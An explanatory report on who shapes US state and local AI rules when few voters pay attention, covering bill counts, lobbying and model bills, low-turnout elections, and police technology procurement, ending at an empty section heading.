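# Who Shapes City and State AI Rules When Few Voters Are Watching

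## Who makes AI rules below the federal level, and how closely do voters watch?

State and local governments make most of the rules on artificial intelligence in the United States. Congress has debated national AI laws but has not passed a comprehensive one, while state legislatures, city councils, agencies, police departments and purchasing offices have written their own rules. These cover chatbots that talk with children, software that screens job applicants, cameras that read license plates, faked videos of real people, and AI data centers.

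Few voters closely follow city and state decisions about AI. The ideas, wording and pressure behind the rules can come from companies and their trade associations, advocacy organizations, police, professional networks of officials, and sometimes ordinary residents. Any organization that tries to influence policy is an *interest group*, whether it is a software company or a civil liberties charity. How much these groups can shape AI rules depends partly on who has the power to decide and how many people are paying attention at the time. Nearly all the research on both factors comes from the United States, and it may not apply to countries whose cities have different powers.

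### The forms a rule takes

A *statute* is a law that a state legislature passes. For example, an Oregon statute requires operators of companion chatbots to remind children to take a break at least every three hours, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies. A bill must get through committees and floor votes, and the governor can then veto it. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centers in 2026, but the governor's veto blocked it (Brennen, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026).

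City councils and county boards pass local laws called *ordinances*. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, for example, requires bias audits of software that makes or informs hiring decisions. Brennen found that dozens of cities have paused data center development and a handful have permanently banned it.

A city has only the powers its state allows, so a state legislature can override a city ordinance by passing a statute. This is called *preemption*, which means that a higher level of government bars or overrides rules from a lower one. The federal government has recently tried to preempt state AI laws. In 2025 a group of Republican senators proposed a moratorium on these laws, but the Senate rejected it. That December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from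 states with "onerous" ones.

Legislatures often pass a statute in outline and leave the details to an *agency rule*. California did this in September 2026 with SB 813, which concerns independent verification organizations. These are expert bodies, separate from the AI companies, that assess whether a system meets set safety criteria. The state's Government Operations Agency will decide which organizations qualify, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Its staff will therefore largely decide what counts as enough expertise or independence. Agencies usually publish a draft and invite comments before they adopt a rule, but appointees and civil servants make the decision, and no legislator has to vote on it.

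Below that level, there is less on the public record. A *use policy* is a written set of rules on how an agency may use a technology and share its data, and a police chief or city manager can often adopt one alone. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) names Boston, Santa Cruz County and Grove City among the early adopters of local AI policies, most of which cover the government's own use of AI. It also reports that Seattle's guidelines influenced Washington state law.

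Contracts can also set rules for AI. When a city leases license plate readers, which are cameras that record passing vehicles' plates for police to search, the agreement with the vendor may settle how long the company keeps the data and who else can search them. Purchasing staff and the company's representatives negotiate those terms. The city council may see the contract only as one line in a long agenda, or not at all if the price falls below the threshold for a vote.

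Several of these forms usually apply at once. A California statute, SB 524, requires police to disclose when they have used AI to write a report. A department that buys report-writing software still needs a use policy telling officers when they may use it, and its contract with the vendor may determine which earlier drafts the software keeps. Someone who read only the statute would miss much of what governs how officers use the software.

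### How many rules there are

Nearly all published totals cover state bills and statutes, because bills are much easier to count than policies or contracts. Goodwin counted more than 1,500 AI bills in statehouses in 2026. Engine, a group that represents startups, gives the same figure in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), spread across 45 states, for an average of more than 30 bills each. The number has grown quickly from the 191 bills that Hatz and colleagues give for 2023. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, counted 634 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025 in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

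Most of these bills fail. About 150 became law in 2025, though counts vary. Goodwin cites 150 from a Stanford University report, MultiState has 144, and Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, has 159. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*, say roughly 100. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, counts far fewer, with 20 passed out of 210 bills. FPF included only bills that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI, which excludes laws that bind only state agencies. Its count is useful for understanding what companies must do, but not for measuring all legislative activity on AI.

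The 2026 totals are not final. Brennen counted 109 AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, and listed 28 data center laws separately. Illinois and California have added more since. In a December 1 review of the year, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, found that nearly every state with an active session had introduced AI legislation (CCIA 2026).

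Federal pressure may have reduced the number of states enacting AI laws, but states are still passing them. Twenty-nine states had enacted AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 39 a year earlier. Brennen did not find that party control or federal broadband money explained the drop. About 61% of states where Republicans hold both the legislature and the governorship had enacted something, compared with 69% of those where Democrats do, and states with more broadband money at stake did not clearly hold back. There is a better case that the pressure changed what the laws cover. Trump's order exempted child safety and data centers from its campaign against state AI laws, and those were among the areas where states were most active, though Brennen concedes that both would probably have drawn attention anyway.

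Fewer state AI bills regulate AI companies than the totals suggest. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, used a keyword system to pick out 3,124 bills that clearly concerned AI from about 1.45 million state bills, and checked the system against the National Conference of State Legislatures' own AI database. A language model then sorted the bills into regulatory, promotional and procedural, and people validated the sorting. Of these bills, 61.7% were regulatory, roughly one in eight promoted AI, and one in four were purely procedural, meaning they set up a task force, ordered a study or asked for a report without creating substantive policy.

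These are shares of introduced bills, and "regulatory" is a broad category. MultiState sorted the 144 laws that passed in 2025 into narrower groups. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio and video made with AI. Another 27 contained no mandate, and 22 put duties only on government. Just 28, about a fifth, placed specific mandates on private developers or deployers of AI, and most of those were narrow, often limited to one profession or use. The laws most likely to draw organized business opposition are therefore a small part of the total, and a legislator can vote for several AI laws in a session without opposing a technology company.

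Many of the people who count these bills work for the businesses the bills would regulate, or sell to them. Goodwin advises companies, CCIA and Engine argue for them, and MultiState reserves its state-by-state summaries for subscribers. University centers also count bills, but steady, bill-by-bill tracking is a professional service that few voters have any reason to pay for.

### Concern about AI and attention to AI rules

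Large majorities of Americans want AI regulated. Nine in ten support guardrails on AI systems, and 86% favor mandatory independent safety standards for developers even if they slow development, according to the 2026 Quinnipiac University polling that Kalkar and colleagues cite. The second result is more telling because the question included a tradeoff. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that in September the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the year.

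Concern differs from *salience*, which is how much an issue matters to the average voter compared with other issues. A voter can be alarmed about AI and still vote on the price of groceries, and many evidently did something similar in the fall of 2026. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) put the economy, healthcare and the Iran war at the top. An AP-NORC survey that did ask about AI put the economy and living costs well ahead of it, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

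The Pew Research Center asks voters to rate each issue separately, so a respondent can call a dozen issues very important. In Hartig (2026), *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. The AP question asks for one top issue, which comes closer to measuring salience in the strict sense. A subject like AI fares worse on that question because it may be many people's fourth or fifth worry.

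Data centers are at least starting to be an exception. The EconoTimes article also cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their own community. A data center occupies a specific site and draws on the local power grid, and residents can find out when the council will vote on it. These features help explain why dozens of cities have acted on data centers. A contract for hiring software gives residents nothing comparable to object to.

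Party labels do little to help voters who aren't following AI legislation. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. That preference is no guide to many state bills. By Brennen's count, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products in 2026. The parties differed mainly on the provisions, which a voter would have to read past a bill's title to find. Republican-backed bills were more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight.

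Most people probably know little about particular AI bills or contracts. The most direct test would be to ask them to name an AI law in their own state, but the less direct evidence all suggests the same thing. The average state has more than 30 bills, most of which never pass, which makes them hard to follow. In the Niskanen Center's *How Rich White Residents and Interest Groups Rule Local Politics* (2020), Sarah Anzia, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies interest groups in city politics, gives the example of a tax incentive for a business. She says pollsters do not ask about it and most residents probably do not know it is being considered. An AI purchase seems at least as obscure, though that is an inference from a different kind of decision.

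California's SB 813 does not require AI developers to obtain independent verification. In a 2025 poll by Fathom, an organization that promotes such verification, 67% of respondents had a positive impression of the idea, though few had probably heard of it before the pollster described it. Mandatory independent standards had 86% support. A voter who heard that California had passed a first-in-the-nation law on independent AI verification could reasonably conclude that the state had done what the 86% wanted, unless they knew what the law said.

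### Who votes and who speaks

Jesse Rhodes, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told the Niskanen Center that turnout in city elections is often below 20% of eligible voters, and in some communities only 5, 6 or 7%. One reason is that many cities hold their elections on a different day from state and national ones, which also affects policy. Turnout is much higher in state legislative elections because most states elect legislators on the same November ballot as Congress, but people vote in them with national questions in mind.

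Low turnout matters more because local voters differ from other residents, as Rhodes, Raymond La Raja and Brian Schaffner found. Ordinary surveys include too few people from any one town to compare groups within it, so they used large data sets with modeled estimates of residents' political preferences and compared these with local officials' positions. White residents were much more likely than Black or Latino residents to vote in local elections, and elected officials were much closer ideologically to white residents. Differences by class were smaller, mainly because richer and poorer residents of the same town tended to want similar things.

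Public meetings draw an even narrower group. In *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick used minutes from planning and zoning meetings in the Boston area to match people who spoke about housing to voter records. The speakers tended to be older than other residents, and were more likely to be male, own their homes, have lived in the area a long time and vote in local elections. They also opposed new housing far more often than the general public.

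Both findings come from general local politics or housing, and AI could differ. Homeowners have a reason to attend a hearing on a proposed apartment block next door. Hardly anyone has a similar reason to attend one on renewing a software contract, so attendance is probably lower, and those who do come may include more activists and vendors than neighbors.

### What local officials knew

Voters' inattention might matter less if the officials they elected were well prepared. Hatz and colleagues surveyed elected officials of counties, municipalities and townships twice, 524 of them in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, with ChatGPT's release in between. The answers are dated, as they come from a time when states were introducing fewer than 200 AI bills a year, but they are a useful record of where local government started.

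Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. The increase was largest among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, while support among Democrats rose from 75% to 84%. ChatGPT may not be the only cause, since other things happened in the same months. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%. Across the survey, 83% expected more surveillance, and majorities backed stricter data privacy rules (80%) and bias audits of hiring systems (52%).

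In the survey, 52% of officials said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make a decision about AI, and 30% said they would. An official who feels uninformed has good reason to welcome a draft, a briefing or a sample policy from someone who seems to know the subject. Voters, who have less reason to study AI, were probably no better informed.

Most of the officials (57%) thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make AI-related policy in the next few years, while 30% thought it likely. Some may have been thinking of a broad AI ordinance rather than the purchasing decisions they would soon face, such as leasing cameras or buying hiring software.

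## Why does public inattention help organized groups?

When few people follow a decision, those who do usually have a financial interest or a cause to advance. Political scientists have explained why that matters, and several have tested their explanations on state bills and city budgets. Almost none of this research concerns AI, but applying it to AI rules is a reasonable inference, since the same part-time legislators and sparsely attended city councils make those rules.

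### A $3 cost and a $250,000 gain

Suppose a city of 100,000 people is considering a rule that would require every department to buy a product that only one software vendor sells. Each year, the rule would cost each resident $3, or $300,000 in total, and earn the vendor $250,000, so the city as a whole would lose $50,000.

A resident who wants to stop the rule has to learn that it exists, read it and spend an evening at a council meeting. Suppose she values that time at $40 and the rule would cost her $3 a year. If her speech lowers the chance of passage by one percentage point, her expected saving is three cents a year, so it makes sense for her to stay home. The vendor can hire a lobbyist for $20,000. If the lobbyist raises the chance of passage by ten percentage points, the vendor's expected gain is $25,000 in the first year.

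The residents could outspend the vendor if they pooled their money, since 50 cents each would raise $50,000. But every resident benefits if the rule is defeated, whether or not she paid, so each has a reason to let others pay. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to act on a shared interest unless members get something extra for joining or have no choice about paying. Small groups with large individual stakes do better, and a single company doesn't need to coordinate with anyone.

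James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, later sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The vendor's rule is an example of what he called client politics, in which a few people benefit and many bear the cost. A law requiring bias audits of hiring software instead spreads a small benefit across many job applicants and puts the cost on a few companies. Wilson thought such laws needed a skilled advocate who could stir up public feeling, often after a scandal. Vendors and a union would both lobby hard over a bill letting companies replace call center staff with chatbots, because both have a lot at stake. When a policy's costs and benefits both fall on nearly everyone, no group has much reason to lobby, and public opinion matters more.

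Hankinson, Magazinnik and Weissman found some evidence that groups turn out when more is at stake. They compared 164 American cities by how much value a group could extract from developers in return for permission to build. Where that amount was one standard deviation higher, construction unions were 11 percentage points more likely to appear before local legislative bodies to ask for better labor agreements. They compared cities at one point in time, so something else about the high-value cities might explain the difference, though they controlled for political ideology.

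The $3 example is simpler than most real cases. A city's use of AI may slightly reduce every driver's privacy and seriously harm one person whom the software misidentifies. That person has a large stake but usually discovers it after the vote. The arithmetic also doesn't show whether a rule is good. If the software saved each resident $5 a year, the vendor's lobbying would leave the city better off.

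### Why officials go along

Olson's argument explains who organizes, but not why elected officials, who need residents' votes, would side with the vendor. Political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied that question through the rules on who may buy and control companies in Europe and Japan, a subject on which managers had strong views and most voters had none. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, a chapter of his book on the subject, Culpepper (2010) wrote that his main finding was that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". He called policymaking on low-salience issues *quiet politics*.

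Business has two advantages in quiet politics, lobbying capacity and deference to its expertise. Lobbying capacity is the staff, money and standing relationships to press a case at every stage of a decision. Legislators and reporters defer to companies because they rely on them to explain technical subjects and have little reason to seek a second opinion if voters aren't interested. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, add that governments generally want to provide a favorable environment for business, so they need to hear what businesses require.

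Public attention weakens both advantages. A politician whose voters care about an issue gains by learning about it, and a newspaper gains readers by investigating it. Companies then have to find allies and persuade the public, and legislators hear many views besides theirs. The companies still have more money than most of their opponents, but a legislator who sides with them risks losing votes.

Officials seem especially likely to defer to vendors when buying AI. Most of the local officials Hatz and colleagues surveyed in 2023 felt unprepared to make decisions about AI, and the vendor is often the only party to the purchase who knows how the product works.

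### Noisy politics and who wins it

The best-known evidence that business loses when the public is watching comes from the political scientist Mark Smith. He examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the biggest spenders on lobbying in Washington, had taken a position. Cornelia Woll's *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying*, in American Affairs, reports that he found the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

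That finding offers little reassurance about local software purchases. The Chamber speaks for businesses of every kind, so it tends to act on issues that unite them, such as taxes or labor law, and the public notices those issues. A company that wants one city's contract doesn't need other businesses' support and will rarely draw much public attention. Smith's result therefore fits Culpepper's theory quite well.

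Culpepper's evidence came mostly from the mid-2000s, before the populist politics of the following decade. In the introduction to a 2021 special issue of *Politics & Society* on how well his argument had held up, Morgan and Ibsen argue that no issue is quiet by nature. In March 2014 only 13% of British adults named Europe among their top three concerns for the next election, but within a few years Brexit dominated the country's politics. In Switzerland, the collapse of Swissair in 2001 exposed high pay for managers who had failed. Campaigners gathered the 100,000 signatures needed for a popular vote, and 67.9% of voters approved limits on executive pay in 2013 despite business opposition.

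People can deliberately draw public attention to an issue, and those who do are often the ones who lost while few were watching. Businesses can do this too, even on technical subjects, where it is harder. German banks wanted looser European rules on how much capital they had to hold. They persuaded other companies and unions that strict rules would reduce lending to small and medium-sized firms, and the campaign won looser requirements. Swiss business leaders helped defeat a higher inheritance tax by warning that investors would leave.

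British companies that opposed Brexit issued similar warnings and failed. Morgan and Ibsen attribute the difference largely to unity. Swiss businesses took a common position, while some British manufacturers and hedge funds favored leaving the European Union and many firms kept quiet to avoid offending customers.

Hungary may be the more useful comparison for AI. Viktor Orbán's government campaigned loudly on culture and immigration, while its dealings with foreign manufacturers were not part of the public debate. A legislature could likewise hold angry hearings about AI and jobs while the state's purchasing office signs an AI contract that nobody mentions. In *Quiet politics in tumultuous times*, a reply to the special issue, Culpepper (2021) wrote that business now faces a changed world but that quiet politics "seems alive and well".

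### Lobbying as free help

In 2006, Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed that much lobbying is a *legislative subsidy*, in which lobbyists give like-minded legislators information, drafting and political advice to help them do more of what they already want to do. This differs from the common view that lobbyists trade money for votes or try to change legislators' minds. Hall and Deardorff noticed that lobbyists spend a great deal of time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if the aim were to persuade them.

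A state senator may have one aide with 200 hours to spend on new bills in a session. If each bill takes 100 hours to research, draft and defend, the senator can pursue two. If an organization then offers her a finished draft on a subject she cares about, with a briefing memo and two expert witnesses, the work falls to 20 hours and she pursues that bill. She may have favored five bills equally, and nobody has changed her mind, but the organization has still decided which of the five gets her time.

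This kind of subsidy matters most when nobody is watching, because public attention is the main thing that could direct the senator's time elsewhere. It also affects a bill's details, since she may agree with the purpose and accept a definition, an exemption or a limit on lawsuits that she would have written differently. In a bill on automated decision tools, those clauses can determine which companies the law covers.

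### Who used ALEC's model bills

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) offers a good test of the subsidy idea. It brings companies and mostly Republican state legislators together to write *model bills*, which are template laws that legislators can adapt and introduce in their own states. Conservative activists founded ALEC in 1973, and it has since added a model bill on AI. Hertel-Fernandez, in *Who Passes Business’s “Model Bills”?* (2014), reports that ALEC had about 2,000 legislators as members at the time, roughly a third of all state legislators, and that they paid $50 a year. Companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000, and some paid far more to sponsor events.

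At ALEC, legislators and companies drafted bills together on task forces organized by subject. A draft needed the task force's approval and then the board's. According to *New York Times* reporting that Hertel-Fernandez cites, corporate members sometimes blocked drafts that most of the legislators preferred. Legislators then took the approved bills home along with research, talking points and offers of expert witnesses. In the early 1990s, ALEC reported answering 100 to 200 research requests from legislators a month. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, recalled that he would take ideas back from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit" and call them his own.

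Hertel-Fernandez chose to study ALEC because it made no campaign contributions, so donations from the group couldn't explain any success its bills had. He expected the bills to do best where legislators already leaned toward business and had little *policy capacity*, meaning the staff, time and expertise to develop their own proposals.

His first test combined a leaked ALEC scorecard for 1995, which listed 231 enactments across the states, with a survey of state legislators from the same year. It compared 49 states, leaving out Kentucky because its legislature was not in session. States whose legislators spent the least time on policy, as opposed to campaigning and constituent services, would be expected to pass 14 ALEC bills, compared with about two where legislators spent the most. The median state passed three. The gap between the least and most professional legislatures was 11 bills among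 the most conservative states and three among the most liberal, where it was too small to distinguish from chance.

Hertel-Fernandez then looked at 1,236 legislators in ten states. Slightly more than half had written or sponsored at least one ALEC bill, as had about 36% of non-Republicans. He used committee leadership as a rough measure of resources, because committee chairs usually have staff and subject knowledge. Legislators with no leadership posts took about 17% of their bills from ALEC, while those with three or more took 7%. Among the most conservative legislators, the figures were 35% and 10%. Among the most liberal, the number of leadership posts made no detectable difference, as the subsidy theory predicts, since legislators have no use for free help with bills they oppose.

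The evidence has weaknesses, several of which Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges. ALEC compiled the scorecard itself, but for internal use, and he matched nearly all the listed bills to real laws in the ten states. The data cover only one year. He notes that the same states did well in later scorecards, but the correlation with 1995 was 0.43 for 2009 and only 0.21 for 2008, which is weak evidence that the pattern lasted. The results are also correlations, so other explanations are possible. Junior legislators lack staff, but they may also use ready-made bills because they are keener to build a record quickly.

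Legislators' own accounts make the capacity explanation more believable. Gene Whisnant, an Oregon representative, told an interviewer that his staff consisted of his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week outside the session. Patrick Hope, a progressive Virginia delegate, said "We don't know what we don't know" when he tried to explain why some of his allies introduced ALEC bills.

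Lynda Powell, another political scientist, argued instead that interest groups have more sway in full-time, well-staffed legislatures, because seats there are worth more and campaigns cost more. Both claims can be true, since she was writing about donations and Hertel-Fernandez about drafting. If so, more staff would make legislators less dependent on outside drafts but could make them more dependent on donors.

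Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Understaffed state Legislatures can give business the opportunity*, counts 16 states where legislators spent about half their time on the job, earned barely $20,000 and had very little staff. He found that these legislatures were the most open to organized national businesses, which he considered ironic because the case for part-time "citizen legislatures" is that they stay close to ordinary people. Legislators like these now face AI bills too, and most of them have less background in AI than in crime or taxes.

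### Interest groups in city hall

Researchers studying Congress have found little evidence that interest groups have much influence. One large study followed more than 1,000 groups on 98 national issues and found almost no relationship between a group's resources and whether it got what it wanted. Anzia (2019), in *Looking for Influence in All the Wrong Places*, thinks researchers were studying the wrong level of government. Washington has many groups that oppose each other, while cities have fewer groups, some of which face no organized opposition.

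Anzia also objects to measuring influence by policy change. A group that already has the policies it wants doesn't want change, so a study of new laws would make it look inactive. Studies of votes also miss proposals that a group blocked before anyone voted, as she points out in *Most research finds little evidence that interest groups influence US politics* (2019). Comparing the policies in force across many cities avoids the problem, because those policies reflect past victories as well as recent ones.

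She surveyed municipal leaders in 2015 and 2016 and found that the most active groups across the country were chambers of commerce, real estate developers, neighborhood associations, police unions and firefighter unions. Small towns had few active groups beyond the local chamber. In larger cities, business groups and public employee unions seldom opposed each other, because they usually wanted different things.

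*Main Street's Power Players*, City Journal's review of Anzia's book, reports that cities with very active public safety unions spent $13 more per resident on police and $20 more on fire services than cities where those unions were slightly active. Cities with very active chambers of commerce lost an extra $9.50 per resident in revenue to business tax breaks. In a city of 100,000, that comes to $950,000 a year, but few residents would notice their share. Anzia told the Niskanen Center that, as of 2016, cities with more active police unions were less likely to have put body cameras on officers. This is her closest finding to AI because it concerns a technology that records what police do.

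These are comparisons between cities, and a large, well-funded police department may have an active union because of its size. Carreri, Teso and Yu (2025) write that scholars still know little about how often police unions engage in local politics or how effective they are.

Housing is an exception. Anzia found little sign that neighborhood associations or environmental groups held up construction, but cities with more homeowners permitted much less of it. A city where 75% of residents were homeowners was 40% less likely to permit multifamily housing than one where 25% were. These homeowners got their way without a formal group. That fits Olson's reasoning, because a homeowner worried about their house's value has far more than $3 at stake.

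Anzia also expects public concern about an issue to rise and then fade, while the groups with a regular stake in it remain. Her book *Local Interests* (2022) describes how Seattle passed a police accountability law after a federal investigation into excessive force. A few months later, the city's contract with the police union rolled back some of the reforms. Activists were furious, but the public usually can't sit in on contract bargaining.

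### Elections on a quiet day

Low turnout can give organized groups another advantage. If the city of 100,000 has 70,000 eligible voters, and 2,000 of them are city employees and relatives who always vote, that group makes up about 14% of the people voting at 20% turnout but less than 5% at 60% turnout. Turnout tends to be lower in cities that hold elections *off-cycle*, on a different day from national ones. The Manhattan Institute estimates that three-quarters of American cities and towns with more than 20,000 people hold off-cycle elections, and that 18 states require them. That share may be falling, since Sightline (2024) reports that more than 50 large cities have moved to the national election day in the past two decades.

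Dynes, Hartney and Hayes (2021), in *Off-Cycle and Off Center*, compared about 1,600 large American cities to see whether election timing affected policy. Public employees usually want more spending on city workers than residents of conservative cities do. In those cities, governments elected off-cycle spent more on city workers than residents preferred. The effect appeared only on issues where an organized group disagreed with the typical resident.

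A newer study, *The Electoral and Policy Effects of Election Timing* (de Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw, 2026), found less effect on policy. It followed medium and large cities and counties from 1990 to 2022 and measured what happened when they changed their election dates. Moving to the date of national elections more than doubled turnout and made the electorate younger and less white, but had no clear effect on overall spending, average pay or the number of government employees.

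The newer study compares the same cities before and after a switch. This is a stronger design than comparing different cities, which may differ in many ways besides election dates, but it doesn't settle the matter. City spending and staffing both fell by roughly 3.5% after a switch, though the margins of error just barely include no change. The study averages over liberal and conservative cities, while Dynes and colleagues found an effect only where residents and public employees disagreed. It also leaves out police and firefighter pay, where it acknowledges organized groups would be most likely to benefit. Election timing probably matters somewhat for a few well-organized groups but little for city policy as a whole.

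For AI rules it probably matters even less, since higher turnout makes voters more representative without making them better informed about a software contract.

### When the advantage goes to advocates

These mechanisms can also help advocacy groups. Suppose a city is considering an ordinance that would require a council vote before police buy surveillance technology, and that it would cost each of 20 vendors $5,000 a year. Together they would lose $100,000 a year, but they have a collective action problem because no single vendor will pay a $20,000 lobbyist to save $5,000, and each would prefer that another did. Meanwhile, an advocacy organization with one lawyer who has drafted the same ordinance for other cities can subsidize a sympathetic council member's work by offering the draft almost for free.

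Companies can solve this by forming a trade association, and they have more reason to do so as an ordinance spreads from city to city. Until they do, a small group that knows the subject may face little informed opposition. Citizen groups can be influential even in Washington, where business lobbyists outnumber theirs. Woll's essay cites research in which participants were more likely to name citizen groups as central players, and other work that links policy change more often to advocacy groups than to business.

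In the states, Hertel-Fernandez found no group on the left or in organized labor that matched ALEC. A progressive bill clearinghouse called ALICE opened in 2012, but it had no legislators as members and far less money than ALEC. His results therefore show that a shortage of policy capacity helped the one organization equipped to fill it, which in 1995 was a business group.

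## How are AI rules made when no one votes on them?

A model bill needs a legislator to introduce it and a majority to pass it, but a city can buy an AI system (a process called procurement) without either, and the contract then largely serves as the rule. The department that wants the software usually picks it, the vendor often supplies the contract, and staff may write a use policy later. Catherine Crump, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, described how this happens in policing in *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (2016).

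### From a free trial to a routine

A police chief in a city of 100,000 might want software that drafts officers' reports. In the full process, the city publishes a request for proposals and several vendors respond. Staff score the proposals, watch the best few vendors demonstrate their products and negotiate a contract with the winner. In some cities the council then votes on the contract. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 19 employees who handled technology in seven American cities, found that cities often acquired AI through a shorter process.

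The vendor might start by offering the chief a free trial. Because the trial is free, the department accepts the company's standard terms without negotiating. When the trial ends, the vendor quotes $24,000 a year. If the city requires competing bids and a council vote only above $25,000, the chief can pay without either. For smaller sums, an employee can use a city purchasing card. If the department later wants a bigger package, it can adopt a contract that another government has already signed with the vendor. Officials call this piggybacking, and it often leaves no chance to renegotiate. By then officers have used the software for a year or more, possibly without anyone having asked for a use policy.

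The prices in this example are invented, but Johnson and colleagues found that cities do acquire AI through free tools, spending thresholds, purchasing cards and piggyback contracts. The last step in the example may never happen. The UNC School of Government's *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* cites a survey in which more than one in three public servants were unsure whether their organization had a formal AI policy.

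A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that spending thresholds exist to sort purchases by risk, measured in dollars. That is sensible for trucks and office furniture, where the expensive mistakes are usually the bad ones, but the price of an AI tool is a poor guide to the harm it can do. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the company behind it. Palantir, a data analysis company, donated its predictive policing software to New Orleans. An IT director in another city said his department had little control over, or knowledge of, what others bought below the threshold. Cities can close this gap. One of the seven cities studied sent even donated software through a central review.

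The full process also has weaknesses. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it would give residents wrong answers. Vendors often shared little unless staff asked, and staff who were new to AI did not know what to ask. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

The researchers found their seven cities through personal contacts, and the group leaned toward large ones. Three of the seven had already set up a separate review for AI purchases. Smaller cities probably have fewer checks.

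### What three councils knew

A federal grant can also let a department buy equipment without the council questioning it, because councils usually question purchases when departments ask them for money. Crump calculated that two Department of Homeland Security programs alone awarded $18.3 billion to state and local governments between 2003 and 2014. Few programs recorded how much was spent on surveillance, but 113 governments used a Justice Department program to buy license plate readers in its 2012 program year. The grants in her three case studies did not require local elected officials to help choose the equipment.

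In 2008 Seattle's city council authorized the police chief to accept about $3.6 million to train first responders for terrorist attacks. The police spent $82,500 of it on a small surveillance drone in 2010. Council members learned of the purchase from the press in 2012, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the Federal Aviation Administration for its records of drone users. In May 2012 the council accepted nearly $5 million for a wireless network with cameras, which the police described as a way to watch port facilities and the shoreline. The department then also put cameras in residential parts of downtown, and reporters later revealed that the network could track anyone carrying a wi-fi device. The mayor ended the drone program in 2013 and kept the network switched off.

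Oakland's staff were more open. In July 2010 they asked a council committee to accept $2.9 million for a Domain Awareness Center, a hub that would combine feeds from cameras and other sensors around the city. The committee agreed in under two minutes. The full council then approved the grant with no public comment, as one of 65 items on its consent calendar, which members pass in a single vote.

Three years later, the staff asked for up to $2 million more, a few weeks after Edward Snowden's disclosures about National Security Agency surveillance. This time about a dozen people objected, and by March 2014 one meeting had 149 people signed up to speak. The council restricted the center to the port and asked a group of residents to draft a privacy policy. It adopted their draft unanimously in 2015, five years after first approving the system.

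In San Diego, a regional police information-sharing agency that no city council ran won $418,000 from the Justice Department in 2007 to develop facial recognition that officers could use from a tablet. Officers had 178 of the tablets by the time journalists and the Electronic Frontier Foundation told the public about them in 2013. The agency belonged to an association of local governments, whose public safety committee had nine law enforcement members and six elected officials. Ron Roberts, a county supervisor on the association's board, said "it would have been impossible to know what was going on". A review proposed giving elected officials a one-vote majority on the committee, but police chiefs and sheriffs objected, and the board settled on an equal split. The board adopted a use policy in 2015.

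Crump chose these cities because someone had exposed the purchases and left a good record, so they cannot show how common such cases are. Oakland's case is the most awkward for reformers, because the council had the facts in 2010 and did not act on them. After its own controversies, Seattle passed an ordinance that makes departments get council approval before acquiring surveillance equipment, but Oakland's staff had already done much of what that ordinance requires.

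### Agreements to keep quiet

Police departments sometimes sign *nondisclosure agreements*, contracts in which they promise to keep information about their purchases secret. The best-known examples in American policing concern cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a phone tower to locate phones. The FBI required local police to sign an agreement before they could get the devices from the manufacturer, Harris Corporation. In 2015 the New York Civil Liberties Union won the release of the agreement that the sheriff of Erie County, New York, had signed. The agreement required the sheriff's office, if the FBI asked, to seek dismissal of a criminal case rather than reveal information about the device.

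Those agreements predate the current AI products and came from a federal agency as much as from a vendor. The confidentiality clause in an ordinary software contract is milder. It typically covers prices and technical documents, and requires the city to warn the company before releasing them under a public records request, so the company can object. Vendors have a fair reason to want this, since competitors file records requests too. But an AI vendor's technical documents may be the only place it records how often its system is wrong, so a clause meant to protect trade secrets can keep residents from learning the error rate.

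### Contract clauses as rules

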